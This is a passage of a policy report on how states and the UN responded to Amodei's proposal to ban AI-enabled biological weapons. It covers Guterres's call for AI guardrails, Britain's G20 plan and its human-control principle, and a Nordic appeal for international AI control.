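
Searches found no Council resolution or presidential statement on AI-enabled biological weapons from the weeks after the meeting, and no state that had publicly adopted Amodei's proposal. Global Issues reported that members were about to adopt a counter-terrorism statement on 11 September, but that statement wasn't a response to his speech because it came first.

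The Council returned to AI on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems, ways to evaluate and verify their risks, and the safeguards those risks required. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible and independent oversight, and said that companies had to be accountable. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which in his view had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account.

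Most of this resembles Amodei's second and third proposals, on verification and testing, much more than his first. Guterres mentioned the life sciences as one of several areas where AI could amplify risks, but the treaty he asked for concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. A secretary-general can encourage states to negotiate but has no vote in the Council and cannot submit a resolution.

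Britain did the most visible follow-up work on AI in general. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had announced the G20 plan in his General Assembly speech on 22 September, so it was not a reply to Amodei. *PM speech at UNGA* (Burnham, 2026) set out how Britain would "deliver leadership in a changing world". According to *Burnham*, a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB, he offered Britain as an honest broker that could develop global principles and standards for AI. He pointed to Britain's ties with the United States and the EU and its work with China, India and Brazil.

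By late November the plan still had little public detail. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore promised to put AI at the heart of the G20 presidency and to publish the full priorities after the Miami summit. He was answering an MP's question about cyber threats, and neither of them mentioned biology. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office.

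Britain thus had its own candidate for a simple principle that everyone could support, though it addressed loss of control instead of biological weapons. It has some chance of wide support, since Russia also told the Council that human control came first. But control is harder to define than a biological weapon, and states could endorse the principle while disagreeing about almost every system it might apply to. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. A bioweapons agreement would also need both countries' support.

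Governments could reasonably start work on such an agreement at the G20, but it would be a poor place to conclude one. All five permanent members of the Council belong to the G20, so talks there could show whether the governments with vetoes agreed on a text. None of the eight states outside the BWC is an individual member, although the African Union, which is a member, represents several of them. G20 declarations also aren't treaties, so a promise made there would need another step before it bound anyone.

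Two days before the Council meeting, Norway and Finland launched an appeal for international control over AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, NTB reports. Some of these countries could sponsor a ban, but the appeal covers much more than biological weapons and began before Amodei made his suggestion.

A Council member could still take up Amodei's proposal. Liberia holds the rotating presidency in December, which lets it schedule meetings and choose themes. Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave the Council at the end of the month, so a government that wanted a ban in 2027 would also have to persuade five new members.
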